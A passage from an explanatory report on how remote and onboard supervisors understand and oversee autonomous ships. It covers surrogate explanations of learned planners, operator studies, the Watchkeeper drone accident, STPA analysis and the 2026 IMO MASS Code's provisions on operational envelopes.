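The explanations so far rely on costs that engineers defined and named, which a learned planner may not have. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties for the results, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. This produces a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action, and nobody can read that rule if the policy is a neural network.

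*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, by Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), is about a policy of this kind. The docking agent steers a simulated vessel to its berth in Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. It receives nine inputs, such as the vessel's speed, its heading error and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two. Two layers of 400 artificial neurons each connect the inputs to the outputs, and the network has about 166,000 adjustable numbers. Engineers designed the rewards, so their meaning is known. The agent gained reward by approaching the berth and lost it by coming too close to the quay. The rewards show what the engineers wanted the agent to learn, but not why it is pushing the bow to port at a given moment.

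Gjærum and colleagues explain the agent with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. They let the agent dock many times and recorded what it did in each situation. From these records they built a linear model tree, which works in two stages. It first sorts a situation by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the vessel is more than 50 metres from the berth. Each path through the questions ends in a "leaf", which holds a simple formula for each thruster setting. While the agent steers, the tree runs beside it and calculates how much each input contributed:

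share of input i = wᵢxᵢ / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + …)

Here x is the value of an input and w is its weight in the leaf's formula. Suppose one leaf gives the bow thruster's force in kilonewtons as

2 × sideways distance − 2 × heading error + 0.5 × distance to obstacle + 15

With a sideways distance of 10 metres, a heading error of 5 degrees and an obstacle 20 metres away, the force is 20 − 10 + 10 + 15 = 35. The shares are 50% for sideways distance, −25% for heading error and 25% for the obstacle.

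A later paper by Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, condenses the shares into four for operators: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The operator sees these next to a picture of the vessel and its thrusters. The display takes some learning, since an operator could easily think a high share for velocity means the vessel is going fast, when it means that velocity counted for a lot in the calculation.

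### Clear explanations that are wrong about the system

The shares do not fully explain even the tree's own output. In the example, the constant of 15 kilonewtons supplies more than two-fifths of the force but has no share. If a leaf's formula is only a constant, there is no explanation to display. The shares also leave out the questions that led to the leaf. If the tree reached this formula because the vessel had come within 25 metres of an obstacle, that may be the most important reason for the push, but the display would not show it.

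The larger problem is that the tree does not steer the vessel. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the system's action, and a surrogate such as the tree can give a clear explanation that is not faithful. The first tree had 681 leaves, and its thruster settings differed from the agent's by 8–9% of their range on average. Gjærum and colleagues later reduced the average difference to about 1–2% with a tree of 312 leaves. Small differences can still add up in a tight space, however. When they let this second tree steer along a route close to the harbour limits, it failed where the agent succeeded.

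For policies that choose from a list of actions, researchers often measure fidelity by counting matches:

fidelity = situations in which both choose the same action / all situations tested

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity this way for surrogates of video-game players, and *ReShap* (November 2026) reports the same measure. But two models can output the same action for different reasons.

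Suppose a learned planner turns to starboard whenever a vessel comes within four miles, but the surrogate model used to explain it predicts a turn only when the vessel is on the starboard side. If the other vessel is to starboard in 970 of 1,000 test encounters, the two agree 97% of the time. The display reads: "Turning to starboard because the vessel is on the starboard side." This explanation is easy to understand, agrees with the COLREGs, and usually predicts the turn correctly. A supervisor who believes it will expect the ship to hold its course for a vessel approaching from port, as the rules normally require, but the ship will turn to starboard. The explanation has given the supervisor a worse mental model than "reason unknown" would have.

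Testing people on the surrogate will not uncover this. In the SILVER study, participants were shown game situations and a decision tree, and had to infer which action the tree would choose. They could score full marks without being able to predict the original policy.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes a similar risk with language models that explain their own answers. A convincing explanation can hide the factors that actually produced the answer, and it often persuades people even when the answer is wrong.

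### Asking the real network

A surrogate can be used without relying on its explanations. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses the tree only to search for a situation that is close to the present one but leads to a clearly different action. The docking agent's own network then computes the action for that situation. The operator might learn that if the vessel had been three metres further from the quay, the bow thruster would have pushed with 20 kilonewtons instead of 35. This is certain to be true of the agent, because its network produced the 20-kilonewton figure. The calculation took 0.036 seconds on average.

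Such a statement is limited to one imagined situation, which may be physically impossible. The tree could, for example, change one input without changing another that depends on it. The researchers solved this problem for a simple pendulum but expected it to be much harder for a ship. Still, these statements suit a supervisor's needs rather well, since they are predictions about what the system would do, and a mental model consists largely of such predictions. Nobody has yet tested whether operators learn anything from them.

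The surrogate's errors might also be useful. In their first paper, Gjærum and colleagues noticed that the tree and the agent behaved most differently in episodes where the agent failed to dock. They suggest that a large difference could alert an overseer. This would produce false alarms, because the difference was usually also large at the start of an episode, when the vessel was far from the quay and in no danger. But the overseer would not need to understand the network to use the alert.

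### Building the explanation into the network

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, avoid the surrogate by dividing up the learned system itself. Their planner learned to reach a waypoint among up to six other ships. It consists of two networks. The actor chooses the rudder angle, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, which is how the actor learns. Normally a critic gives one number for the whole situation. Yoshioka and Hashimoto built theirs from separate parts, so that the total is a sum:

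value = value for reaching the waypoint + value for ship 1 + value for ship 2 + …

A low value means that the critic rates the ship as dangerous, and a display can colour the ship accordingly. These values resemble the readable costs of Jose's planner, except that they are learned.

Danger alone doesn't show which ship the planner is responding to. The actor therefore also gives each ship an attention weight, which determines how much that ship affects the rudder. The weights add up to 1, which can mislead: once the planner had avoided every collision in one simulation, an overtaking ship received nearly all the attention simply because nothing else needed it. Yoshioka and Hashimoto multiply attention by danger to get what they call intention. With invented values, on a scale where 1 is the greatest danger:

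| | Danger | Attention | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the encounter: crossing ship | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| During the encounter: oncoming ship | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Afterwards: overtaking ship | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

This is closer to the real system than a tree trained to imitate it, but it may still not be faithful. The attention weights are part of the calculation that moves the rudder, but the danger scores come from the critic, which was used to train the actor and is not used to steer. If the actor learned imperfectly, a ship could look dangerous on the display but have little effect on the rudder.

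Yoshioka and Hashimoto tried another measure of intention, based on how much the chosen rudder angle improves each part of the critic's value compared with going straight ahead. In the same encounter, the two measures rose together at about 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. A supervisor would have received a different account of the same manoeuvre depending on which measure the designer picked. Yoshioka and Hashimoto say experts are needed to judge between the measures.

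Their paper calls the planner comprehensible to seafarers but reports only simulations and no test with people. Osaka Metropolitan University's press release makes a stronger claim in its headline, *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025), but quotes Hashimoto as saying only "I think we can earn the trust of maritime workers". A poster by Yoshioka lists mariners' assessment of the computed intentions as future work.

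### What mariners in Antwerp thought

In *From Sea to System* (2025), Jirak, Maes and colleagues, a research group in Antwerp, planned a survey of mariners on how explanations affect trust and the willingness to use AI. The results appeared in September 2026 in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, by Jirak and colleagues. Of 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch.

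Participants saw still images of a clear encounter and then of a crowded one, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. They first wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. Then they saw the images again with advice from a "maritime assistant", a name the researchers chose because "AI" might put people off. The assistant was simulated, and its explanation was a set of scores for how important speed and rudder were to the decision. These scores give even less of a reason than Jose's single cost.

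Trust in the assistant was moderate and hardly differed between the clear and the crowded encounter (p = 0.936). Participants found its output easy to understand but tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing it.

These results are hard to interpret because the assistant was always right. Most participants had already chosen the expected action, so they had little reason to change their minds, and stable trust was appropriate. The survey cannot show whether they would have noticed bad advice. It also cannot show how the explanations affected trust, since participants rated their trust only after seeing them.

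An experiment outside shipping suggests that explanations may not help people notice bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The Antwerp participants' written comments are more informative than their ratings. Participants expected the assistant to save time and give young officers confidence. They also worried about faulty sensors, false satellite positions, and whether the assistant could cope with one encounter after another. Several feared overreliance. One wrote that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself", and another that "Junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own".

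That fear is reasonable given what Bainbridge wrote about unused skills, and a good explanation could make the problem worse by sparing the officer the work of finding the reason. The survey's procedure suggests a possible safeguard, since participants had to give their own assessment before they saw the assistant's. A supervisor who has several minutes could do the same in at least some encounters, and would then see where his or her expectations differ from the planner's. The Antwerp group used this order to collect independent answers and did not test whether it preserves skill.

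## The Southampton studies: designing and training for remote operators

Kirsty Lynch's doctoral research at the University of Southampton starts with what people in the control centre expect the automation to do, and what they notice when it does something else. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) interviewed people who work with uncrewed survey vessels, predicted the errors they might make, and drew up a list of behaviours for assessing them.

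The accident in the thesis involved a drone because *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), the journal version of one chapter, identified no usable accident involving an uncrewed ship. Drone pilots and ship supervisors both monitor automation remotely, without the physical feel of the vehicle, but drones are faster, so their pilots have less time to respond.

### The drone that had not landed

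Watchkeeper is a British reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands by itself while two pilots monitor it from a ground station. On 13 June 2018, the crew at West Wales Airport brought one in early because of a gusty crosswind. As the drone descended, the landing system displayed each stage and the first pilot read it aloud. The last two stages should have been "ground contact" and "free roll". If the system does not sense the ground within a set time, it abandons the landing, and the drone climbs away and tries again.

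The drone drifted right of the centre line, which did not worry the crew because drones had drifted there before. Air traffic control reported that the drone had touched down. The video then showed grass, apparently not moving, and the crew concluded that the drone had landed beside the runway. They knew from earlier trials that they had to cut the engine quickly after a landing on grass.

But the landing system had not sensed the ground and had already begun another attempt. The first pilot pressed the abort button four seconds after the system abandoned the landing, and cut the engine two seconds later. The drone fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree.

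The display had shown the automatic abort in a small caption, with no sound. It also showed the flight mode, altitude and rate of climb, and the pilots could have seen from any of these that the drone was flying. They were watching the video, which came from a reconnaissance camera that had turned to face backwards to protect its lens.

The crew's mental model did not include the fact that only the words "ground contact" on the display could confirm a landing, because the landing system acts on the contact it senses, whatever a controller sees from the tower. The crew had no aircrew manual to explain the landing system. Their simulator could reproduce about 71 emergencies, although the drone had 760 possible failures and alerts. The simulator also could not combine a missed ground contact with a drift off the runway and a video picture.

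Lynch suggests a more prominent alert with a sound, and either switching off the camera during landing or training pilots in when to use it. For ships, training seems the better choice because the view outside could have saved *Royal Majesty*, even though it misled the drone's crew. A supervisor needs to know what they can and cannot confirm from each source.

This account of what the crew believed is a reconstruction. Lynch built it from the official accident report with four experts.

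### What operators know about their boats

Lynch interviewed 11 people, seven of whom had operated uncrewed vessels. The other four knew the technology from development, trials or certification. Each considered an uncrewed boat surveying a stretch of coast and answered questions, based on the perceptual cycle model, about what they would know, look at and do. A second set of questions covered trust.

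Some of the most revealing answers concern particular subsystems:

- One operator's boat can survive three-metre waves, but its working limit is much lower. In a swell the boat's satellite antenna loses sight of the satellite, the link struggles between satellite and mobile network, and the boat sometimes goes into a mode that holds its position.
- Below 25% engine revolutions, a large change of course puts the same boat into a manoeuvring mode, in which it turns tightly.
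- Pushing the joystick fully forward can overheat the engines.

In the first of these, the sea state affects the antenna, the antenna affects the link, and the link affects the boat's mode. Someone who understood each part separately might still not expect a swell to stop the boat.

Faults also affected trust in subsystems that had not failed. One operator whose AIS stopped working began to doubt the other information from the boat, though not its position. Another lost much of their trust after random, recurring thruster and communication faults that nobody could explain. A third described crews who ignore a familiar warning: "it's always an alarm we don't check that cause it's always an alarm".

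From the interviews, Lynch derived principles for design and training. The ones that bear most directly on knowledge of subsystems are these:

- Show the automation's mode, the health of each system, and whether its sensors are sending current data.
- Give operators a short guide to how each system works and where its limits are.
- Tell them which faults can occur and what each would lead to.
- After a fault, explain the cause and let operators rebuild their trust, for instance through small trials.
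- Keep a log of faults, so that the next watch can learn from them.

These proposals are sensible, and several match what the MUNIN participants asked for, but Lynch left it to later research to find out whether they help.

Only 15% of the coded remarks about decisions concerned the operators' own knowledge and experience, while 53% concerned information from displays, equipment and surroundings. Lynch points out that interviews bring out little of what operators know, so the low figure doesn't mean that knowledge is less important. Learning from colleagues came up three times, compared with 43 mentions of direct experience, but most of the questions were about the participants' own experience. The Norwegian ferry crews, who phone each other to compare methods, would probably have mentioned learning from colleagues more often.

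### Predicting errors from a list of tasks

Lynch next looked for errors that the design of a control centre might cause, using a survey vessel's system that was still under development. A list of 421 operations came from the system's training material, design documents and software tests, and three experts checked it. Only 55 of the operations (13%) are part of a survey that goes to plan, and most of those are checks. The other 366 arise when something goes wrong.

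The next step used SHERPA, a method for identifying how a person could get each operation wrong, for example by leaving it out or doing it to the wrong object. This produced 510 possible errors. The largest group, with 166, was failures to act, such as not switching to manual control. Each error was rated using experts' documents for the system. About 94% were rated unlikely, but 77 errors could endanger the vessel.

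Lynch grouped the more serious errors into 46 and proposed a remedy for each. Several concern subsystems:

| Situation | Predicted error | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The depth sensor fails | not checking the depth on a chart | a prompt to use other sources |
| The vessel responds poorly to a speed command | not checking its speed through the water | a prompt to check it |
| A sensor fails and has a backup | forgetting the backup, or choosing the wrong one | a prompt; clear labels and more space between buttons |
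| Speed through the water is unavailable | not checking the current and the speed over the ground | a prompt to check both |
| A navigation system fails | overlooking it in the list of faults | the most critical faults first, grouped by system |

About half of the 46 remedies include a prompt. A prompt can make up for a gap in the operator's mental model, for example by telling them that a chart can stand in for a depth sensor. But the software can only prompt for faults it has detected, so it couldn't prompt for a silent drift like *Royal Majesty*'s. If there were too many prompts, operators would also stop checking them, as they do with alarms.

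The list also omits cases in which an operator takes manual control but should not have, although it includes several failures to take control. Yet the drone crashed because a pilot intervened when the automation was doing the right thing. SHERPA starts with the tasks an operator is supposed to perform, so it can easily miss actions outside those tasks.

### Starting from what the supervisor believes

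System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better suited to errors of this kind. It treats a ship and its control centre as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. Each controller, whether a person or a program, has a "process model", which is its representation of the state of whatever it controls and how that will respond. A person's process model includes both their mental model and their situation awareness.

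Analysts ask when each command would be dangerous, what the controller would have to believe to give it at that moment, and how that belief could have come about. Cutting the drone's engine at 40 feet was disastrous, but it would have been right if the drone had been on the grass, as the pilot believed. His action followed reasonably from that belief, so the analysis has to explain how he came to hold it.

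Suppose a survey boat like the one in the interviews is working in a heavy swell when a cargo ship approaches at 15 knots. The boat's collision-avoidance subsystem has begun a turn to keep clear. If the link then fails, the boat completes the turn if it is under automatic control, but under manual control it holds its position and does not try to avoid the ship.

The command to analyse is the switch to manual control. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the main command available to a person who is supervising, and list three ways it can be unsafe: an unnecessary takeover, a missing one and one at the wrong time. STPA's standard questions add a fourth, stopping too soon:

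| How the command goes wrong | When it is dangerous here |
|---|---|
| The supervisor does not take control | the boat has not detected the cargo ship |
| The supervisor takes control unnecessarily | the boat is already turning, and the swell is interrupting the link |
| The supervisor takes control too late | no turn can clear the ship any more |
| The supervisor gives control back too soon | the boat returns to its survey line across the ship's bow |

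Take the second row. The supervisor switches to manual control to make a larger turn, the link drops, and the boat stops in the path of the cargo ship, which is one nautical mile away. At 15 knots it will arrive in four minutes. At least three false beliefs could have led the supervisor to do this:

- "The boat has not reacted to the ship." The display shows its present course but not the planned turn.
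- "The link is sound." The screen says "connected", and a video frame several seconds old looks much like a live one.
- "If the link drops, the boat will finish the turn." It did so last week, under automatic control.

Each belief calls for a different remedy. The display could show the planned track and the age of the latest data. The manual control button could be labelled "holds position if link fails", or engineers could change that behaviour. Supervisors could also practise losing the link in both modes. A louder collision warning would suit the first and third rows of the table, but here it would do harm by encouraging the supervisor to take over.

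STPA doesn't guarantee that the analysts will think of the swell. They would need to hear about the antenna from someone who has operated the boat, so interviews like Lynch's are a good place to start.

In their review, Zhang and colleagues find that unsafe human actions concentrate in handovers and emergencies. One analysis they describe found about 51% more hazardous scenarios in operators' decisions during remote control than during supervision. Lynch's list of tasks is consistent with this. But these are counts of the ways analysts can imagine a job going wrong, and a job with more steps has more of them. Supervision might involve fewer kinds of error and still cause more accidents, because operators will spend far more hours doing it.

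### Does practising failures help people detect them?

Zhang and colleagues want operators to show their competence in simulators with degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers, instead of just completing a course. Lynch also recommends practising system faults, and officers seem to need the practice. In a study by Chan and colleagues that Lynch cites, 70% of navigation officers monitoring a radar display did not notice that the gyrocompass was drifting, a fault similar to the one in the hypothetical compass case.

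The evidence that such training works is mixed, and much of what Lynch cites comes from outside shipping. Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced automation failures during training were less complacent afterwards. Krampell and colleagues found that trained drivers were more likely to take control of an automated car in critical situations. Johnson and colleagues trained people working with remotely piloted aircraft to adjust their trust in the automation. A breach of trust then affected them less, but they did not detect more automation failures.

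Zhang and colleagues mention maritime evidence that scripted practice helps remote operators recognise faults, but give no figures. They also warn that trainees in simulators may learn to trust whatever the screen shows, because instructors set up the equipment and trainees rarely question it.

The Southampton studies don't establish whether practising subsystem failures makes supervisors better at detecting them on a real ship. They don't compare supervisors who have practised failures with others who have spent the same time on ordinary operations. In such a comparison, both groups would face faults that neither had seen, preferably some months after training and without warning.

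The faults have to be new because no course can cover them all. Watchkeeper's 760 failures and alerts could form about 288,000 pairs, and the crew faced a failure combined with two misleading circumstances. Training can cover a sample, as long as trainees learn the connections between subsystems well enough to work out unfamiliar cases. An instructor could stop the simulator after a fault and ask trainees what else the fault will affect.

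### What an instructor can observe

Lynch also worked out how to assess teamwork between people and automation. Airlines, hospitals and shipping companies already use behavioural markers, which are observable actions that distinguish good work from bad. Lynch took 79 markers for human teams, kept or adapted 52 for a person working with an automated system, and added nine. The markers for operators include comparing several sources, evaluating a recommendation before accepting it, and acting when a system goes outside its limits. Others describe what the automation should do, such as sharing information early enough to be useful.

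In two one-hour sessions of drone test flights, Lynch saw a little over a third of the operators' markers and about a quarter of the machine's. None of the markers for understanding each other's roles and limitations appeared. This is unsurprising because the flights were uneventful, but it means an instructor would learn little about mental models by watching a normal shift.

Even in an emergency, an operator can act correctly while holding a mistaken belief. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, would have seemed to be checking two sources when they were checking only one. An instructor would therefore have to ask why an operator trusted a source, as well as note that they checked it.

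### Manual skill and the particular ship

Porathe expects supervisors of mature automation to suffer the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Steering from ashore is a different skill from steering on a bridge, because the picture arrives late and the operator can't feel the ship move. One of Lynch's interviewees trusted a boat more after steering it within sight from a portable control unit and seeing how it responded to the weather. This suggests that operators should first steer each type of boat within sight before supervising it on a screen. Taking manual control over an unsteady link just to stay in practice could cause the accident in the worked example, so supervisors should practise in open water with a good link, or in a simulator.

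Much of what the operators knew applied only to their own boat. A supervisor who moves to another boat needs to learn its working limits, what makes it change mode and what it does when the link fails, none of which is part of general seamanship. New operators at one company learn this from colleagues who have been there for a year and, according to one interviewee, "can tell us so many things". A written log would preserve that knowledge after those colleagues leave.

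AI-enabled subsystems make this training harder to prepare. An instructor can simulate a faulty gyrocompass by adding three degrees to the heading, but needs recordings of real failures to simulate what a learned detector misses. If the simulated detector finds every boat, trainees will learn to expect the same at sea.

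## The MASS Code of 2026: what operators are required to know

Lynch's principles for training remote operators are only advice to companies, but a regulator could make such advice a condition of operating a ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) moved toward this in May 2026 by adopting the MASS Code, an international code for autonomous ships. The code's full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

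The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary for governments, and IMO worded its provisions with "should". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will first gather experience with it. IMO plans to start developing a binding version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

The Code applies to cargo ships, so it would not have covered *Korsvika*, a passenger ferry, or *Manawanui*, a naval ship. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage, which probably include the survey boats that Lynch studied.

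### Who can intervene, and from where

Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever mode the ship is in. The master can work from a remote operations centre, but must be aboard if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Leite Neves da Luz writes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the office of master remains, but its location changes.

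The master should receive every alert, approve the voyage plan and any change the navigation system makes to it, and have the means to intervene. The override should be simple to operate, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. The crew of *Manawanui* could switch from autopilot to manual control, but nobody thought to do so in time. A ship might therefore meet the Code's standard for an override and still have the same accident.

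A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators should know the state of the communications link, which systems they can control, which location has control, and when the ship has left its operational envelope. Only one location can have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show which. The owner must document each mode, including which functions are autonomous, who or what supervises them, and how to change to another mode.

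IMO set no limit on the number of ships per operator. But if a government has approved a centre for one ship and the owner adds a second, the government may need to review the assumptions behind its approval.

### Envelopes, fallbacks and alerts

The Code sets limits at two levels. Each automated system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limitations and the division of tasks between people and automation. A hypothetical ship in fog shows how the terms fit together:

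| What happens | Term in the Code | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|
| The fog is too thick for the cameras, but radar is enough to continue safely | degraded state | continues within its envelope |
| The radar fails too | departure from the envelope | enters a fallback state planned in advance, such as slowing down and calling for help |
| The engine does not respond to the command to slow down | departure beyond the fallback state | activates a contingency plan |

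Each system should be able to detect whether it is within its own domain. The crew and remote operators should get an alert when a critical system has left its domain or is about to, and when the ship loses a backup, enters a fallback state, or fails to enter one.

IMO also calls for one alert per situation where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action. An alert that followed these principles would have warned *Viking Sky*'s engineers that low oil could lead to a blackout. Abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should count as alarms.

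All this depends on the software detecting the fault. *Royal Majesty*'s receiver detected that it had lost its satellite signal, so the Code's alerts would probably have prevented that grounding. But they would not warn operators about a gyrocompass that is three degrees out and appears to be working normally.

### How much understanding is "appropriate"?

Crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", verify the system's decisions "as appropriate", and override the system. They should "always be able and prepared to take over", and the system should give them ample time and sufficient information to do so.

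The chapter on software goes further by stating that software should be transparent and explainable in all its decision-making, so that "relevant personnel" have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates. The chapter does not mention AI or machine learning, although IMO's announcement describes the Code as supporting "AI-enabled" ships. The same wording therefore applies to a neural network that detects boats and a planner with hand-written rules. IMO does not define "explainable" or require an explanation to reflect accurately how the system made its decision. The maker of a learned planner could use a surrogate model to explain the planner's decisions, and a government would have to decide whether that was good enough.

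On competence, the Code requires remote operators to have at least the qualifications that seafarers need under the existing international convention on training. They also need:

- training in remote operations, with an evaluation of their knowledge, understanding and proficiency;
- enough understanding of the systems and their components to operate them safely;
- familiarisation with each ship to which the company assigns them;
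- emergency drills, including drills with any crew aboard.

The additional training may matter more than the seafarer's certificate, since navigators did no better than gamers at supervising ferries in the NTNU experiment.

IMO does not specify how well an operator must understand any subsystem, or how to test that understanding. One government could accept a course that ends with questions about the names and functions of the equipment. Another could ask trainees to predict what the ship would do with a faulty gyrocompass, or which boats its cameras would miss at night. Both could reasonably claim to follow the Code. It is also unclear whether "relevant personnel" means the supervisor, the maker's engineers or both.

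Ramidi's opinion article *The MASS Code* suggests a better standard for assessing operators, based on the quality of their decisions, the timing of their interventions and how well they recover, instead of whether they remember a procedure.

A software update may require a new survey of the ship, and the owner should re-evaluate the document that describes how the ship operates. But the Code links an operator's familiarisation to being assigned to a ship, not to later changes in its software, so an update could change which boats a detector misses without anyone having to tell the supervisors. A careful company would tell them anyway, since it has to identify training needs as part of managing safety.

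Under the Code, remote operators should take part in validating the systems, in realistic scenarios, before the ship gets its certificate. This could greatly improve their mental models. One of the Norwegian ferry captains thought that such tests had taught officers a lot, but operators who join the company later won't have taken part in them.

### The case for knowing only the limits

IMO's vagueness would matter less if supervisors did not need a detailed understanding of the subsystems. Norwegian researchers, several of them at the research institute SINTEF, have developed an approach that could reduce this need. In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020) treat the envelope as the basis for dividing tasks between people and automation, designing the interface between them, and testing the ship.

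Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, express the division of responsibility with two times:

- T_MR, the maximum response time, is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.
- T_DL, the response deadline, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself.

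The operator can safely leave the controls when

T_DL > T_MR

and the automation can work out T_DL for itself, so that it knows when to call.

In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) use an ordinary autopilot to show when an operator has to pay attention. In waters with obstacles, an officer has to keep checking whether the autopilot is steering somewhere safe. If engineers connect the same autopilot to an anti-collision radar that gives enough warning of any danger, the officer can do something else until the alert sounds. They conclude that a ship is either autonomous or not at any given moment, and that the operator need not pay attention to it while the ship is autonomous.

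The strongest form of the argument is that people are bad at watching reliable automation, and knowing more about neural networks will not change that. On this view, engineers should prove that the system is safe within stated limits, make it alert the supervisor well before it reaches those limits, and give it a safe fallback in case nobody responds. The supervisor then needs to know only the limits and the fallback. These fit on a page, an examiner can test them, and they stay the same whether the software was learned or written by hand.

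This is an attractive answer to Bainbridge's problem, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who built the system.

It doesn't quite remove the need for a mental model, though, because T_MR includes the time the operator takes to understand the situation. Suppose the automation can keep a ship safe for 12 minutes and an officer needs 3 minutes to reach the bridge. An officer who knows how the subsystems depend on each other needs 5 more minutes to work out what is wrong, so T_MR is 8 minutes and the ship meets the safety criterion. An officer who knows only the limits and the fallback needs 15 more minutes, so T_MR is 18 minutes and the ship fails the criterion.

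Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator ashore is very likely to need less than a minute. They base this partly on an experiment in which seven seconds seemed enough for car drivers, but that experiment is weak evidence for ships.

### When the limits are hard to state

The envelope also needs limits that engineers can describe and the ship can detect. Wind speed and distance from land meet both conditions, but limits for learned subsystems are harder to set. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, who support the use of an envelope, point out in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that AI performs well only in situations it was trained on or otherwise programmed to handle, so its true performance is difficult to quantify.

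Suppose a camera system's stated limits are visibility of at least three nautical miles and waves of no more than three metres. One clear evening, the waves are one metre high and a low grey boat lies in the glare of the setting sun. The network misses the boat because its training images included few like it. Visibility and wave height are well within the system's stated domain, so it raises no alert. It also calculates a long response deadline, because it has detected nothing ahead.

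Engineers could add sun glare to the list of limits once they know it matters. They could also require radar and camera to agree, or allow the system to act alone only by day. Each of these measures makes the envelope safer, but only against known weaknesses. For weaknesses that aren't on the list, it helps if the supervisor knows, for example, that the detector struggles with low boats against the light.

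In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot, co-chair of the marine engineering institute's autonomous ships group, asks which environmental parameters define the boundary and how a vessel determines that it is approaching it. The IMO left both questions to industry and regulators. Talbot considers that appropriate for a goal-based code, but says handling these limits may be the code's most complex part.

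Other ships are similarly hard to predict, even without machine learning. Rødseth and colleagues say it is generally impossible to know what the person at another ship's helm will do in a complex situation, and give this as a reason for keeping human supervision.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) looks at the interval between the alert and the moment a person overrides the system. It proposes using vision-language models, which interpret images with the help of language, to recognise hazards by their meaning and choose a safe manoeuvre. This might catch some dangers that a list of limits leaves out, but it would put another learned subsystem in charge just as the supervisor is trying to understand the first one.

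### An ore carrier with nobody on the bridge

A project announced in June 2026 will test the envelope approach in practice. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), four companies are studying how a 325,000-tonne ore carrier belonging to Polaris Shipping could sail with an empty bridge for part of a voyage. Avikus will define the navigation system, and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will define the changes to the ship. ABS, an American class society (a company that surveys and certifies ships), will review the safety of the concept. Polaris will supply data from its ships, including how long crews take to respond.

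The partners have described the conditions only broadly. The bridge would be empty in low-risk situations such as an open-ocean passage, and The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* adds that traffic would be light. The Code's list of typical limits suggests what a fuller set might look like:

| Possible condition | How the ship would check it | How the check could fail silently |
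|---|---|---|
| Far from land | satellite position and chart | a false position that the receiver reports as valid |
| Light traffic | count of detected vessels | vessels that the sensors miss |
| Good visibility | visibility sensor or cameras | a fog bank some miles ahead |
| Moderate wind and waves | wind and motion sensors | a sensor stuck at a plausible value |
| Sensors and machinery in order | self-tests | a fault that the tests do not cover |

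Numerical limits will need to be set carefully. IMO's example of a traffic limit is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. If the ore carrier and another ship meet head-on at 14 knots each, they close those six miles in just under 13 minutes. Rødseth and Wennersberg assume that sleeping crew might need 20 minutes to respond, in which time the ships would close by 9.3 miles. A ship that must wake somebody when it cannot handle the traffic would therefore have to monitor traffic beyond six miles.

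The partners have not said who would be called, but it would presumably be an officer aboard, because the ship keeps its crew and the study will measure their response times. That officer may be asleep, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's expectation that operators are always able and prepared to take over. The partners would have to argue that a sleeping officer counts as "prepared" if the warning comes early enough.

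Suppose the alarm wakes the second officer at three in the morning. The bridge display shows that one radar has failed, that the approved conditions require two, and that the ship has slowed down and is holding its course. In an empty ocean, the officer needs to know little more than the limits and the fallback to take over the watch, look around and call the captain.

Knowing that the radar has failed is not enough if the cause is an electrical fault that also affects the gyrocompass. The traffic picture still looks tidy, but some of the courses on it are wrong. The officer has to know what else shares that power supply, which sensors feed the picture, how to check the picture without them, and whether the steering controls work in the present mode. A good display can help with the steering controls, but the rest has to come from the officer's existing mental model.

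If the sensors miss a yacht, the system won't call anyone. On a ferry, the navigator might see the yacht and take over, but on an empty bridge nobody is there to see it, however much the crew know. The case for leaving the bridge empty therefore depends on showing that the sensors miss fewer yachts than a tired officer would. Open ocean is still a favourable place to try it, because there are few yachts and usually plenty of room to stop.

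### Knowledge and the power to act

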